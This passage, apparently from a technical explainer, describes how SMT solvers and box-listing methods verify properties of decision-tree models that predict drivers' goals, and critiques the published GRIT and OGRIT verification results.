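Every car reaches exactly one leaf, so exactly one of these rules applies. The left-turn tree works the same way. Its nodes are $t_0$ to $t_4$, and its output is $L_T$. Its tests use the speed *v* and the condition *d*, which is true when the car is in the left-turn lane. A car in the left-turn lane reaches leaf $t_1$. In the other lane, a slow car reaches $t_3$ and a fast car reaches $t_4$.

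The formulas so far describe two unrelated trees. Adding the formula $d = \neg c$ links them by requiring the car to be in exactly one of the two lanes. GRIT's formulas include similar links for the features that do not depend on the goal, such as speed.

The last formula is Bayes' rule. With equal priors, the probability of going straight on is

$$P_S = \frac{L_S}{L_S + L_T}$$

The division is easy to remove. Both likelihoods are positive, so $P_S \le 0.3$ is equivalent to $0.7L_S \le 0.3L_T$. This leaves the solver with linear arithmetic, in which variables are only added together, multiplied by constants and compared.

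Another way to write a tree as a formula is to nest each test inside the one before it, as Kumar (2026) does in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*. The straight-on tree would become "if *c*, then (if *a* > 0.05, then 0.29, else 0.80), else 0.10". Kumar's models predict where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake, but the logic is the same.

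### Proof by refutation

Angle and speed can take infinitely many values, so an engineer cannot test the floor property on every car. Instead, the engineer uses the solver to search for an input that violates the property. The engineer gives the solver the formulas for the trees and ¬Ψ, the negation of the property Ψ. If these cannot all be true at once, Ψ holds for every input. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample, which is a set of values that makes them all true.

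For the ranking property, ¬Ψ is the statement that the car is in the straight-on lane and going straight on is no more probable than turning left. With equal priors, the second part simplifies to $L_S \le L_T$. The solver might return a car in the straight-on lane, angled 0.1 radians to the left and travelling at 5 metres per second. Its likelihoods are 0.29 for going straight on and 0.60 for turning left, so the probability of going straight on is 0.29/0.89 = 0.326 and the ranking property is false.

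A counterexample shows that the trees violate the property, but a person has to decide which of them is wrong. A slow car angled to the left may well be about to turn, even from the wrong lane, so here the property seems too strong. Brewitt and colleagues came to the same view of the Heckstrasse case in the previous section, a counterexample Z3 found when checking this property on GRIT's real trees. They then tried a property that sets a lower bound instead.

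In the invented example, a car in the straight-on lane can reach two leaves in each tree, which gives four cases:

| Angled left | Speed | Straight-on likelihood | Left-turn likelihood | Probability of straight on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | slow | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.326 |
| yes | fast | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.659 |
| no | slow | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.571 |
| no | fast | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.842 |

All four probabilities are above 0.3, so the floor property holds. The margin is small, and a floor of 0.33 would fail.

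The proof depends on the formula that puts the car in exactly one lane. If the engineer forgets it, the solver can place the car in both lanes at once and combine 0.29 with 0.85. That gives a probability of 0.254, which the solver reports as a counterexample. Such mistakes waste time, but they are easy to notice because no real car could produce the counterexample.

Contradictory formulas are more dangerous. If the engineer requires exactly one lane and also, by mistake, requires both, no input satisfies the formulas, so the solver finds no counterexample to any property, true or false. One safeguard is to have the solver first search for any car that meets the property's conditions. If it cannot find one, a proof of the property would show nothing about the tree.

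### How the solver searches

According to Z3's documentation, its default engine is based on a method called CDCL(T). CDCL stands for "conflict-driven clause learning", and T is the theory, here arithmetic. *SMT(LIA) Sampling with High Diversity* (2025) describes CDCL(T) as the main method in cvc5, another widely used solver.

Monniaux (2016), in *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory*, explains how the method divides the work. A Boolean solver treats each comparison, such as *v* < 8, as a plain true-or-false variable and looks for values that satisfy the logic. An arithmetic solver checks whether any numbers fit those values. For the ranking property, the search could run as follows:

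1. The negated property makes *c* true. It follows without any guessing that $s_2$ and $t_2$ are true and that the car has not reached either tree's leaf for the left-turn lane.
2. The Boolean solver guesses that the car is not angled to the left, so $L_S$ = 0.80. It also guesses that the car is fast, so $L_T$ = 0.15.
3. The arithmetic solver finds that 0.80 ≤ 0.15 is false. The search records a new formula, called a *learned clause*, which states that $s_4$ and $t_4$ cannot both be true.
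4. The Boolean solver goes back and makes the car slow. This also fails, because 0.80 ≤ 0.60 is false.
5. Neither speed works, so the car must be angled to the left, and $L_S$ = 0.29.
6. With a slow car, 0.29 ≤ 0.60 is true. The arithmetic solver chooses an angle above 0.05 and a speed below 8, and the search ends with a counterexample.

A solver that guessed in a different order could return a different angle and speed, or find the counterexample at once.

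To prove the floor property, the solver must rule out every case, but it doesn't have to check them one by one. A violation requires $0.7L_S \le 0.3L_T$. If $L_S$ is 0.80, then $L_T$ must be at least 1.87, which is higher than any leaf in the left-turn tree. This rules out both speeds at once. If $L_S$ is 0.29, then $L_T$ must be at least 0.677. The only leaf that high is 0.85, and a car in the straight-on lane cannot reach it. No cases remain, so the property holds.

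Shortcuts like this save little work with four cases, but two trees of GRIT's maximum depth can have 128 leaves each, which makes 16,384 pairs with one leaf from each tree. Monniaux notes that learned clauses can cut off branches of the search early, because a clause learned in one part applies throughout the search.

### Listing the leaves as boxes

The same properties can be proved without an SMT solver, because each leaf of a tree covers a box in feature space. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) starts with a box at the root that contains every possible input, and each test narrows the range of one feature. The box for the 0.29 leaf contains all cars in the straight-on lane with an angle above 0.05 radians, at any speed. The tree gives the same output everywhere in a leaf's box, so one check covers the infinitely many inputs inside it.

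With two trees, an input can reach a given pair of leaves only if the leaves' boxes overlap. The example has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs, and four are impossible because their two leaves require the car to be in different lanes. Four of the other five are the rows of the table above. The fifth covers every car in the left-turn lane and gives a probability of 0.10/0.95 = 0.105 for going straight on. These five overlaps contain every possible input, so checking a property on each of them proves or refutes it.

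*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) presents VoTE, a tool that works this way. VoTE goes through the trees one after another, narrows the box at each test, and drops a combination as soon as its box is empty. If a property fails, it returns the whole box as the counterexample, which is more informative than a single input. In the example, the box would show that the ranking property fails for every slow car in the straight-on lane that is angled to the left.

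An SMT solver is more convenient when the properties vary, because each new property is a new formula. VoTE has built-in checks for two kinds of property, and users have to program any others. Listing boxes also becomes slow when a model combines many trees, because the number of combinations multiplies with each added tree.

### Properties that compare two inputs

The ranking and floor properties each concern one car at one moment, but other properties compare two outputs. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) gives an example: if a model denies someone a loan and the person's income then falls, the model should still deny the loan. Either decision could be reasonable by itself, so showing a violation takes two runs of the model. Computer scientists call this kind of property a *2-safety property*.

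A solver can check such a property if the formulas contain two copies of the model, each with its own variables. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) describes this technique, called *self-composition*, for neural networks, and it works equally well for trees. Extra formulas specify how the two inputs are related, and a counterexample is a pair of inputs.

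Suppose the engineer wants to prove that being in the wrong lane never raises the straight-on likelihood. The first copy describes a car in the straight-on lane. The second copy, whose variables have a prime mark, describes a car in the left-turn lane with the same angle and speed. The solver looks for a pair that satisfies

$$c \wedge \neg c' \wedge (a = a') \wedge (v = v') \wedge (L'_S > L_S)$$

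The car in the left-turn lane always has $L'_S$ = 0.10. The car in the straight-on lane has $L_S$ = 0.29 if it is angled to the left and 0.80 if it is not. A violation would need 0.10 to be greater than 0.29 or 0.80, so no violating pair exists and the property holds. Brewitt and colleagues ran this check on each of GRIT's 47 trees.

This property concerns one tree's likelihood, but a planner uses the probability, which can behave differently. In the example, slowing down never lowers the straight-on likelihood, because the straight-on tree does not test speed. But if a car in the straight-on lane with an angle of 0 slows from 10 to 5 metres per second, its left-turn likelihood rises from 0.15 to 0.60, so the probability of going straight on falls from 0.842 to 0.571. A proof about the probability needs two copies of both trees.

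"All else equal" also needs a careful definition. Moving a car from the left-turn lane to the straight-on lane changes two features: whether it is in the correct lane for turning left, and whether it is in the correct lane for going straight on. Changing only one of them would describe a car in both lanes or in neither. When both change, the property holds in the example, where the probability of going straight on is 0.105 in the left-turn lane and at least 0.326 in the straight-on lane.

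A property that Brewitt and colleagues checked at Heckstrasse has a related weakness. They expected a prediction to become no less certain as a car approaches its goal. Their formula requires the paths to both goals to get shorter, but not by the same distance. A car driving towards a junction gets closer to both exits at about the same rate, but the formula as printed also covers cases in which one path shortens by 1 metre and the other by 30. A counterexample to it might therefore not correspond to any real drive.

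Some comparisons need only one copy of the model, because one of the two inputs is known. Chen and colleagues start from a given input and look for the smallest change that alters the model's output. They show that for a single tree, this takes time proportional to the number of nodes. For example, a fast car in the straight-on lane with an angle of 0.04 radians has a 0.842 probability of going straight on. Increasing the angle by just over 0.01 radians lowers this probability to 0.659.

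Nobody can prove that small changes to the input *never* matter, because a tree's output jumps at its thresholds. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani point out that any classifier has inputs right next to a boundary between two answers, and those inputs always violate such a property. It is more useful to measure how much of the input space has this problem. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026), Naik, Garg and colleagues divide the space into regions and count those in which a change to a few chosen features can change the answer. In the example, changing the angle can change the most probable goal only for slow cars in the straight-on lane, which are covered by two of the five boxes. The count doesn't measure how often real cars are in those boxes, which depends on traffic.

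### Soundness and completeness

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes three results a verification method can return: the property holds, the property is violated, or the result is unknown. A method is *sound* if the property holds whenever the method returns "holds". It is *complete* if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real.

Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound method can approve a faulty predictor. Testing on samples is unsound if someone treats "no failure found" as proof. In an example from Kumar, a model of 100 trees should not predict sliding at sites more than 2.5 km from a free face, such as a river bank, when the shaking is weak. Kumar tested the model on a grid of 1.6 billion points and found no violation, but Z3 found one in 0.19 seconds, at 2.501 km. The violations lay in a strip about five metres wide, which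 fell between the grid points.

An incomplete method can still be useful if it is sound and fast. VoTE has a quick check that takes the lowest and highest leaf of each tree without checking whether one input could reach both. In the example, this approach combines the lowest straight-on leaf, 0.10, with the highest left-turn leaf, 0.85. This proves that the probability of going straight on is never below 0.105. For cars in the straight-on lane, the probability is in fact never below 0.3, but the bound of 0.105 is too low to prove it, so the result is "unknown" and a more exact method is needed.

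Listing all the boxes is sound and complete because a tree has a finite number of leaves. An SMT solver is also sound and complete in principle when the formulas use only linear arithmetic because, as Kumar notes, the procedure for such formulas always terminates. But a solver may run out of time on a large model.

These guarantees also assume that the solver has no bugs, and Monniaux warns that highly optimised solvers probably have some. A false counterexample is easy to catch by running the trees on it, as Kumar did for every counterexample. A false proof is harder to catch because it gives no input to test. Some solvers can record the steps of a proof so that a separate, simpler program can check each one.

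A solver proves the formula it is given, which may differ from the property the engineer intended. Brewitt and colleagues report a proof that turning left is the most probable goal for a car in Heckstrasse's left-turn lane, but the formula in their appendix swaps that goal with going straight on and matches the straight-on property that failed. The OGRIT paper, *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions*, has a similar mismatch. According to its text, a stopped car should have a higher probability of turning right when the oncoming lane is hidden than when the ego vehicle can see that the lane is empty, but the printed inequality is reversed.

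Both are probably slips in the write-up, because the results in each paper fit the sentences better than the formulas. But if someone had given Z3 the wrong formula, Z3 would have returned an answer without warning. Engineers can catch many such errors by testing the formula on a few inputs where they already know whether it should be true.

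## What has been proved about trees that predict drivers' goals

The published results cover six properties of GRIT and three of OGRIT. Brewitt and colleagues checked four of the GRIT properties at Heckstrasse and the other two on each of GRIT's 47 trees. The OGRIT results come from *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions*. The GRIT and OGRIT papers both used Z3.

| Model | Property | Outcome |
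|---|---|---|
| GRIT, Heckstrasse | In the left-turn lane, turning left is the most probable goal | Proved |
| GRIT, Heckstrasse | In the straight-on lane, going straight on is the most probable goal | Refuted |
| GRIT, Heckstrasse | In the straight-on lane, the probability of going straight on is above 0.2 | Proved |
| GRIT, Heckstrasse | The prediction never becomes less certain as the car nears its goal | Refuted |
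| GRIT, 47 trees | Being in the correct lane for a goal never lowers its likelihood | Proved for 43 |
| GRIT, 47 trees | For a stopped car, an oncoming vehicle never lowers the likelihood of a goal across that vehicle's lane | Proved for 44 |
| OGRIT | Hiding the oncoming lane never makes the prediction more certain | Proved |
| OGRIT | A stopped car is more likely to be turning right onto a main road if the oncoming lane is hidden than if it is visibly empty | Refuted |
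| OGRIT | A roundabout exit known to be the fourth never has a higher likelihood than one whose number is hidden | Proved |

### Lanes at Heckstrasse

From the west, Heckstrasse has one lane for turning left and one for going straight on, so it seems reasonable to expect the goal matching the car's lane to be rated the most probable. Z3 proved this for the left-turn lane.

That proof implies a strict limit on the straight-on tree. By the priors worked out earlier, going straight on is about 4.8 times as common as turning left, so turning left ranks first only if its likelihood is more than about 4.8 times that of going straight on. Since no likelihood can exceed 1, the straight-on tree must give every car in the left-turn lane a likelihood below about 0.21, whatever the car's speed and angle and whatever the traffic around it.

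In the straight-on lane, the property fails even though the priors favour the expected goal. The counterexample is the stationary car described earlier, which is angled slightly to the left and has a 0.2014 probability of going straight on. Brewitt and colleagues then relaxed the property and proved that, for any car in this lane, the probability of going straight on is above 0.2.

The lower bound of 0.2 could be raised by at most 0.0014, because the counterexample shows that the probability can be as low as 0.2014.

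The floor also depends heavily on the priors. With the leaf values in the counterexample, a probability above 0.2 requires prior odds of more than 4.74 to 1 in favour of going straight on, and GRIT's odds were about 4.78. The floor therefore holds if 82.7% of drivers go straight on but fails if 82.5% do. Anyone who updates the priors with a new traffic count has to run the proof again, even if the trees stay the same.

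### Certainty on the way to a goal

Z3 also refuted the expectation that a prediction should not become less certain as a car approaches its goal. With two goals, the expectation is that the higher of the two probabilities should not fall.

Brewitt and colleagues use the same car in the straight-on lane to explain the failure. (Their text places it on the eastern approach, but the counterexample they refer to is on the western one.) At first, GRIT gives the left turn a probability of 0.80. If the car then continues along the road without changing lanes, the evidence for a left turn weakens and the probabilities of the two goals move closer together. Brewitt and colleagues concluded that "our original intuition about what should be true was incorrect". That seems right, because a driver can behave misleadingly at first, and a predictor that responds to the later evidence will often become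 less certain for a while.

The formula is a poor test of the intuition. As the previous section described, it lets the paths to the two goals shrink by very different amounts. It also tracks only the goal that was more probable at the greater distance. Suppose the left turn has a probability of 0.80 at 78 metres, and going straight on has a probability of 0.95 at 40 metres. The prediction has become more certain, but this violates the formula because the left turn has become less probable. A counterexample to the formula therefore does not always contradict the intuition.

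### Two checks on every tree

The other two GRIT properties concern the likelihood from a single tree, so Brewitt and colleagues could check them on all 47 trees. A check took 65.2 milliseconds per tree on average, or about three seconds for the whole set. Engineers could easily repeat such checks whenever they retrain the trees.

The correct-lane property from the previous section held for all but four trees. In each of those four, being in the wrong lane makes the goal look more likely for some combination of speed, angle and traffic.

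The property about oncoming traffic applies when a car has stopped with a clear road ahead and its driver may want to turn left across the oncoming lane. A vehicle approaching in that lane should not lower the likelihood of a left turn, because it gives the driver a reason to wait before turning. If the lane were empty, a driver who wanted to turn left would probably have gone. This property held for 44 trees.

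A tree that never tests the oncoming distance passes the second check automatically, because the car reaches the same leaf with or without an oncoming vehicle. This is probably common, since many goals, such as most right turns in Germany, don't require a driver to cross an oncoming lane. A tree that never tests the lane passes the first check in the same way. Such results are true but give no evidence that the tree has learned anything sensible about lanes or traffic. The counts also don't measure how badly a tree fails. A fall in likelihood from 0.97 to 0.96 counts as one failed tree, and so does a fall from 0.9 to 0.1.

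The oncoming-traffic formula is also much narrower than the sentence it represents, which covers any oncoming vehicle. The formula only compares an oncoming distance of exactly 20 metres with one of exactly 100 metres, the value that represents an empty lane. It also represents "no stopped vehicle in front" as a completely clear road, which leaves out cases where a car is stopped behind one that has just started to move.

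A proof for an oncoming vehicle 20 metres away also covers some other distances, because a tree's output changes only at its thresholds. If the tree's only threshold for that distance is 30 metres, the result holds for every distance below 30. But if the tree has another threshold at 15 metres, a vehicle 10 metres away may lead to a different leaf, and the proof doesn't apply to it. This gap matters because a driver has the most reason to wait when the oncoming vehicle is close.

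An engineer can easily fix this by requiring the distance to be less than 100, rather than setting it to 20, and letting Z3 search for a value that violates the property. The arithmetic stays linear. A tree that passed the published check could fail this one, so the English sentence is true of at most 44 trees.

### When OGRIT cannot see the oncoming lane

OGRIT's properties concern occlusion. Each compares a car when some information is missing with a similar car when the information is available.

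A prediction should be no more certain when the oncoming lane is hidden than when it is visible. Z3 proved this for junctions where the other car can go straight on or leave the main road to the left. The paper's heading for this result refers to the vehicle in front, but the sentence and formula under it concern oncoming vehicles.

This formula is broader than the GRIT formula for oncoming traffic, because Z3 can assign any distance and speed to the visible vehicle. It is also stricter than the English sentence, because it requires the goal that is more probable when the lane is hidden to be at least as probable when the lane is visible, whatever the ego vehicle then sees. Proving the formula therefore also proves the sentence.

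However, a good predictor probably would not have this property. Suppose a slow car has a 0.7 probability of going straight on when the oncoming lane is hidden from the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle could see that the lane was empty, the probability would rise to 0.8, because the driver is not taking a chance to turn left. If it could see a vehicle approaching, the probability would fall to 0.6, because the driver may be waiting for that vehicle to pass before turning. If the two cases are equally common, 0.7 is the correct probability when the lane is hidden, since it is their average, but the fall to 0.6 violates the property.

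If occlusion is unrelated to the driver's goal, the probability of a goal with the lane hidden should be an average of its probabilities with the lane visible. Those probabilities can all be at least as high as their average only if they are equal. So for any predictor with accurate probabilities, seeing the lane can be guaranteed never to lower the probability only where oncoming traffic carries no information about the driver's goal. More information reduces uncertainty on average, but a particular observation can increase it.

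The proof's meaning for OGRIT is therefore unclear. Perhaps neither tree uses oncoming traffic in this situation, in which case the property holds automatically. Or perhaps occlusion *was* related to drivers' goals in the training data, for example because buildings hid the oncoming lane more often on some approaches than on others. Printing the relevant branches of the two trees would resolve this.

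The roundabout property is better justified. At Neuweiler, the roundabout in the training data, drivers rarely use the fourth exit, which leads back to the road they came from. If the ego vehicle did not observe where a car entered, it cannot determine whether an exit is that car's first or fourth. The exit's likelihood should then be a compromise between the likelihoods for the possible exit numbers, so a known fourth exit should score no higher than an exit whose number is unknown. Z3 proved this, but only for a car exactly 50 metres from the exit and exactly aligned with its lane.

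As with the 20-metre vehicle, each fixed value stands for a range. Brewitt, Tamborski and colleagues print an abridged tree for roundabout exits, in which one distance threshold is 84.73 metres and one angle threshold is 0.61 radians to the right. The figure omits the branch that a well-aligned car would follow, and other thresholds there may narrow the ranges. The paper gives no reason for fixing the two values, so a reader might wonder whether the property fails outside those ranges.

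### The right turn that failed

OGRIT's third property concerns a car that has stopped at a junction, pointing straight ahead, whose driver may want to turn right onto a road with higher priority. A right turn should be less probable when the ego vehicle can see that the oncoming lane is empty than when the lane is hidden, because a hidden lane may contain a vehicle that the driver is waiting for.

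Z3 found a counterexample in which another vehicle is stopped 8.5 metres in front of the car. Brewitt, Tamborski and colleagues point out that a driver in this position would stop regardless of oncoming traffic. The explanation is sensible, and it means the property lacks a condition that GRIT's property about oncoming traffic had included two years earlier.

The paper doesn't report running Z3 again with the condition added. Z3 returns only one counterexample per run, so there may be others with no vehicle in front. The paper doesn't give the two probabilities in the counterexample either. The English sentence requires a *higher* probability when the lane is hidden, so even a tie would violate it. A tie would mean only that the occlusion didn't change the probability in this case, whereas a large difference in the wrong direction would be a real fault.

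The printed formula is little help. Its inequality is reversed, as described in the previous section, and it omits most of the conditions in the sentence: that the car has stopped, that it is pointing straight ahead, that the visible lane is empty and that everything else is equal. Taken literally, it compares any car whose oncoming lane is hidden with any car whose oncoming lane is not, so it would fail for reasons unrelated to occlusion. The published counterexample fits the sentence, so the code presumably included more than the printed formula does.

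An earlier version of the paper reports a proof of nearly the same property, with a formula that does require the car to be stopped and pointing straight ahead. The main difference is that the earlier property concerns the *likelihood* of a right turn, while the later one concerns its *probability*. This could explain why the results differ, though the trees may also have changed between versions. Suppose that hiding the lane raises the likelihood of a right turn from 0.5 to 0.6 and that of a left turn from 0.3 to 0.5, since a driver turning left may also be waiting for hidden traffic. With uniform priors and no other goals, the probability of a right turn falls from 0.625 to 0.545, so the later property fails even though the earlier one holds.

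The same gap affects both of the properties that Brewitt and colleagues checked on GRIT's 47 trees, since those also concern likelihoods.

### Who is wrong, the tree or the property?

Z3 refuted three properties outright, and each time the researchers concluded that the model's behaviour was reasonable or might be. They said the left-turn prediction from the straight-on lane might be correct, gave up their intuition about certainty, and attributed the failure of the right-turn property to the vehicle in front.

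Checking a property can be worthwhile even if the property is wrong, as long as someone studies the result. People find it hard to write down everything they expect of a predictor, and a counterexample shows them a specific situation they overlooked. The counterexample with a vehicle 8.5 metres ahead makes the missing condition obvious, whereas an accuracy score on recorded traffic would not have revealed it.

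If researchers revise the property after every refutation, the model can never fail, and the final list will consist of statements it happens to satisfy. Brewitt and colleagues, for example, proved the 0.2 floor after the stronger property had failed, and 0.2 is just below the 0.2014 in their counterexample. The floor is useful as a measurement of how low the probability can go. It is much weaker as a test, because nothing in the paper suggests that 0.2 is the level a safe car would need, or that they would have rejected the trees if the minimum had been 0.1.

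There may also have been more reason to doubt the trees in the straight-on case. Brewitt and colleagues cite the car's slight angle to the left as part of the evidence for a left turn. But this car is angled only 0.03125 radians and has a likelihood of 0.04874, while the printed tree for going straight on gives 0.291 to cars in the same lane angled more than 0.05 radians.

If the printed tree is the verified one, turning this car slightly further left, with nothing else changed, makes the likelihood of going *straight on* six times as high. The probability of going straight on then rises from 0.20 to at least 0.58, even if the left-turn tree gives its maximum of 1, so GRIT changes its prediction from a left turn to straight on. This is probably because the straight-on tree puts all the more sharply angled cars in one leaf but divides the others further by features such as speed.

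That looks like a fault in the tree. A two-copy check could have found it by testing that turning further left never raises the likelihood of going straight on, but no such property is among the nine. The counterexample was a useful clue, but Brewitt and colleagues' explanation of it made the model look more sensible than it was.

The counterexample is also odd because the car is stationary but has an acceleration of −1. A real car going forwards could have those values only at the instant it stops. The refutation is still useful, because each leaf covers a range of inputs and more ordinary cars may reach the same leaves. But a person judging the prediction needs to see the whole range, which Z3's single example doesn't show.

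Researchers could revise a property at one site and still test it fairly by checking it at another where they have not yet looked at the results. Bendplatz, a crossroads in the same dataset, also has marked lanes for different exits, so it would suit a property revised at Heckstrasse. Researchers could also decide before running the solver which results would lead them to change the trees.

### Plausible predictions and safe ones

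Most of these properties describe what a sensible prediction looks like, so they can be called *plausibility properties*. A *safety property* would instead rule out an output that could lead the car into danger. Brewitt and colleagues introduce verification as a way to guarantee safety, but their example of what they can verify, that "certain nonsensical predictions will not be made", is a plausibility property.

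A predicted goal can match the driver's lane and still be wrong. In Cruise's 2022 crash, the software predicted that a driver in a right-turn lane would turn right, but the driver went straight on. That prediction would have satisfied a property requiring the most probable goal to match the lane. GRIT has been proved to satisfy such a property at Heckstrasse, so it will make a similar error if a driver goes straight on from the left-turn lane, ranking the left turn first for as long as the car is in that lane. This ranking is reasonable, because most drivers in the lane do turn left. But safety depends on whether the less likely goal keeps enough probability for the ego vehicle to prepare for it, and a property about ranking does not guarantee that.

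Properties that compare two situations also set no absolute limit on how certain a prediction can be. OGRIT's proof about hidden traffic only limits how certain one prediction can be relative to another. A model that gives a goal a probability of 99.9% in both situations satisfies that property, so the proof would not have prevented an overconfident prediction like Zoox's in Las Vegas.

The 0.2 floor comes closest to a safety property, because it gives a planner a lower bound that holds for every car in the lane. It would matter to an ego vehicle waiting to pull out of the side road, which would be in danger if it ruled out an approaching car going straight on. An ego vehicle coming the other way would be in danger from an unexpected left turn across its path. It would need a floor for turning left from the straight-on lane, which none of the nine properties provides.

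## How the cost of proof grows with more trees, and with neural networks

Z3 would probably need little computation to prove that GRIT always gives unexpected left turns at Heckstrasse some minimum probability, because only two of GRIT's trees apply to a car from the west. Developers who want more accuracy often combine many trees or use a neural network, and both make proof harder. How much harder depends on the model's size and how much of the input space the property covers.

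### One tree

The easiest property to check is *robustness*, which means that small changes to one particular input cannot alter the model's answer. Chen and colleagues check it for a single tree by measuring how far the input is from the box of each leaf. If a feature already lies in the range that the leaf requires, it does not have to change. Otherwise it has to move to the nearer end of that range. All the features may move at once, so the distance to a leaf is the largest move that any one feature has to make. The smallest change that alters the answer is

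$$r^* = \min_{i}\ \max_{t}\ \text{dist}\big(x_t,\, I_{i,t}\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the value of feature *t*, $I_{i,t}$ is the range that leaf *i* requires for that feature, and the minimum is over every leaf that gives a different answer.

Speeds and angles have different units, so Chen and colleagues rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1. In the three-leaf tree from the first section, suppose that a change of 20 metres per second or 0.5 radians counts as 1. A car measured at 9 metres per second and an angle of 0.02 radians reaches the leaf for fast cars, so the tree predicts that it will go straight on. To reach the leaf for slow cars with a small angle, its measured speed must fall by 1 metre per second, a distance of 0.05. To reach the leaf for slow, angled cars, its measured angle must also grow by 0.03 radians, which makes the distance 0.06, the larger of the two rescaled changes. The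 nearer leaf is 0.05 away, so the prediction cannot change if the measurement errors are below 1 metre per second in speed and 0.025 radians in angle.

Storing a range for each feature at each node takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. A tree of GRIT's maximum depth has at most 255 nodes, so eight features require about 2,000 ranges.

### Many trees

With two trees, a graph can show which pairs of leaves are possible. This one is for the invented straight-on and left-turn trees used earlier to explain solvers, and each line joins two leaves whose boxes overlap:

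```
Straight-on tree                     Left-turn tree

0.10  left-turn lane   ────────────  0.85  left-turn lane

0.29  straight-on lane,              0.60  straight-on lane,
      angled left      ────────────        slow
                         ╲      ╱
                           ╲  ╱
                           ╱  ╲
                         ╱      ╲
0.80  straight-on lane,────────────  0.15  straight-on lane,
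      not angled                           fast
```

The five lines represent the five possible cases found earlier. No line joins two leaves of the same tree, because an input reaches only one leaf in each tree.

With a third tree, a possible output needs three leaves whose boxes all share a point. Chen and colleagues prove that it is enough to check that the boxes overlap in pairs. For example, suppose three leaves require a speed above 5, a speed below 8 and a speed between 6 and 12 metres per second. Each pair of ranges overlaps, and all three overlap between 6 and 8. Intervals that all overlap in pairs always share a point, and so do boxes, because a box is just one interval per feature. Other shapes can lack this property. Three sticks laid out as a triangle touch in pairs, but no point lies on all three. If we draw each leaf as a point and join two leaves with a line when their boxes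 overlap, each possible output of *K* trees is a *clique*, a set of points in which a line joins every pair, with one leaf from each tree.

If each tree has at most *n* leaves, there are at most $n^K$ ways to pick one leaf from each. The number of features, *d*, sets another limit. The trees contain fewer than *Kn* thresholds between them, which cut the range of each feature into at most *Kn* pieces and the whole input space into at most $(Kn)^d$ cells. The output is the same everywhere in a cell. Chen and colleagues use a general result about graphs of boxes to get a slightly larger figure, and give the time for exact verification as

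$$\min\{\,O(n^K),\ O((2Kn)^d)\,\}$$

When a model has many trees and few features, the limit based on features is much lower than the one based on trees. Kumar's earthquake model has 100 trees with up to 32 leaves each, but only four features. The tree-based limit, $n^K$, is about 3 × 10^150 combinations, and the feature-based limit, $(2Kn)^d$, is about 1.7 × 10^15. Both are worst cases, and a solver usually does far less work. Z3 typically solved Kumar's queries about this model in under 5 seconds.

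Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in 2016 that the problem is *NP-complete* when both the number of trees and the number of features can grow. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof for a related problem that helps to explain the difficulty. The proof starts from a logic puzzle made of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", where the task is to make every clause true. Each clause becomes a small tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The outputs can add up to the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution, so a program that could always find an ensemble's highest output quickly could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

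Making the trees shallower does not reliably help. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) reports that later work found the result largely carries over to ensembles whose trees contain a single test.

GRIT is near the easy end of this scale. Bayes' rule involves a division, but the probability of goal *g* is above a floor *c* exactly when

$$(1-c)\,P(g)\,L_g - c\sum_{h\neq g}P(h)\,L_h > 0$$

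Each tree adds an amount to this sum that depends only on the leaf reached. For this purpose, GRIT is a tree ensemble with one tree per goal. With 128 leaves per tree, two goals allow 16,384 combinations of leaves, three allow about 2.1 million and four allow about 268 million. Many of these combinations are impossible because the trees share features such as speed. OGRIT would count as four trees at a roundabout with four exits, since it uses the same tree for each exit with different feature values. The number of combinations becomes unmanageable only if a predictor uses many trees per goal. Ten trees for each of two goals would allow about 10^42.

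### Faster ways to search

A program may need to examine only a few combinations, even when there are 10^42. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the search as a *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. As Chandra and colleagues describe it, each test in a tree has a variable that is 0 or 1, each leaf has a variable for whether the input reaches it, and the constraints keep these variables consistent. A MILP solver can minimise a quantity, so it can search directly for the smallest change to the input that alters the answer.

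Chen and colleagues search for cliques instead. They merge the trees in small groups and replace each possible combination of leaves in a group with a single box. Adding up the highest value in each group gives an upper bound on the total output. This bound is sound but can be too pessimistic, like the quick check in the box-listing tool VoTE. Further merging tightens the bound. On a model trained on HIGGS, a physics dataset, the MILP method took 68 minutes per example on average and the clique method took 1.29 seconds. The clique method gave a weaker guarantee. On average, it showed that input changes up to 0.0022 could not alter the prediction, when the exact limit was 0.0028.

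Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) point out in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* that each round of merging takes far more computation than the one before, and that the method yields a counterexample only if it runs to the end. Their tool, Veritas, picks one leaf at a time. It adds the values of the leaves picked so far to the highest value each remaining tree could contribute, then continues with the most promising partial combination.

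The earlier two-tree example had a floor of 0.3 for going straight on from the straight-on lane, which is violated only if $0.3L_T - 0.7L_S$ is at least 0. If the search picks the 0.29 leaf from the straight-on tree, the left-turn tree's value $L_T$ is at most 0.60, so the expression is at most 0.18 − 0.203 = −0.023. If it picks the 0.80 leaf, the expression is at most 0.18 − 0.56 = −0.38. Both bounds are negative, so the search proves that the floor holds without picking a leaf from the left-turn tree.

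If Veritas runs out of time, it still reports an upper and a lower bound on the answer. It can also maximise the difference between the outputs for two inputs, so it can check 2-safety properties.

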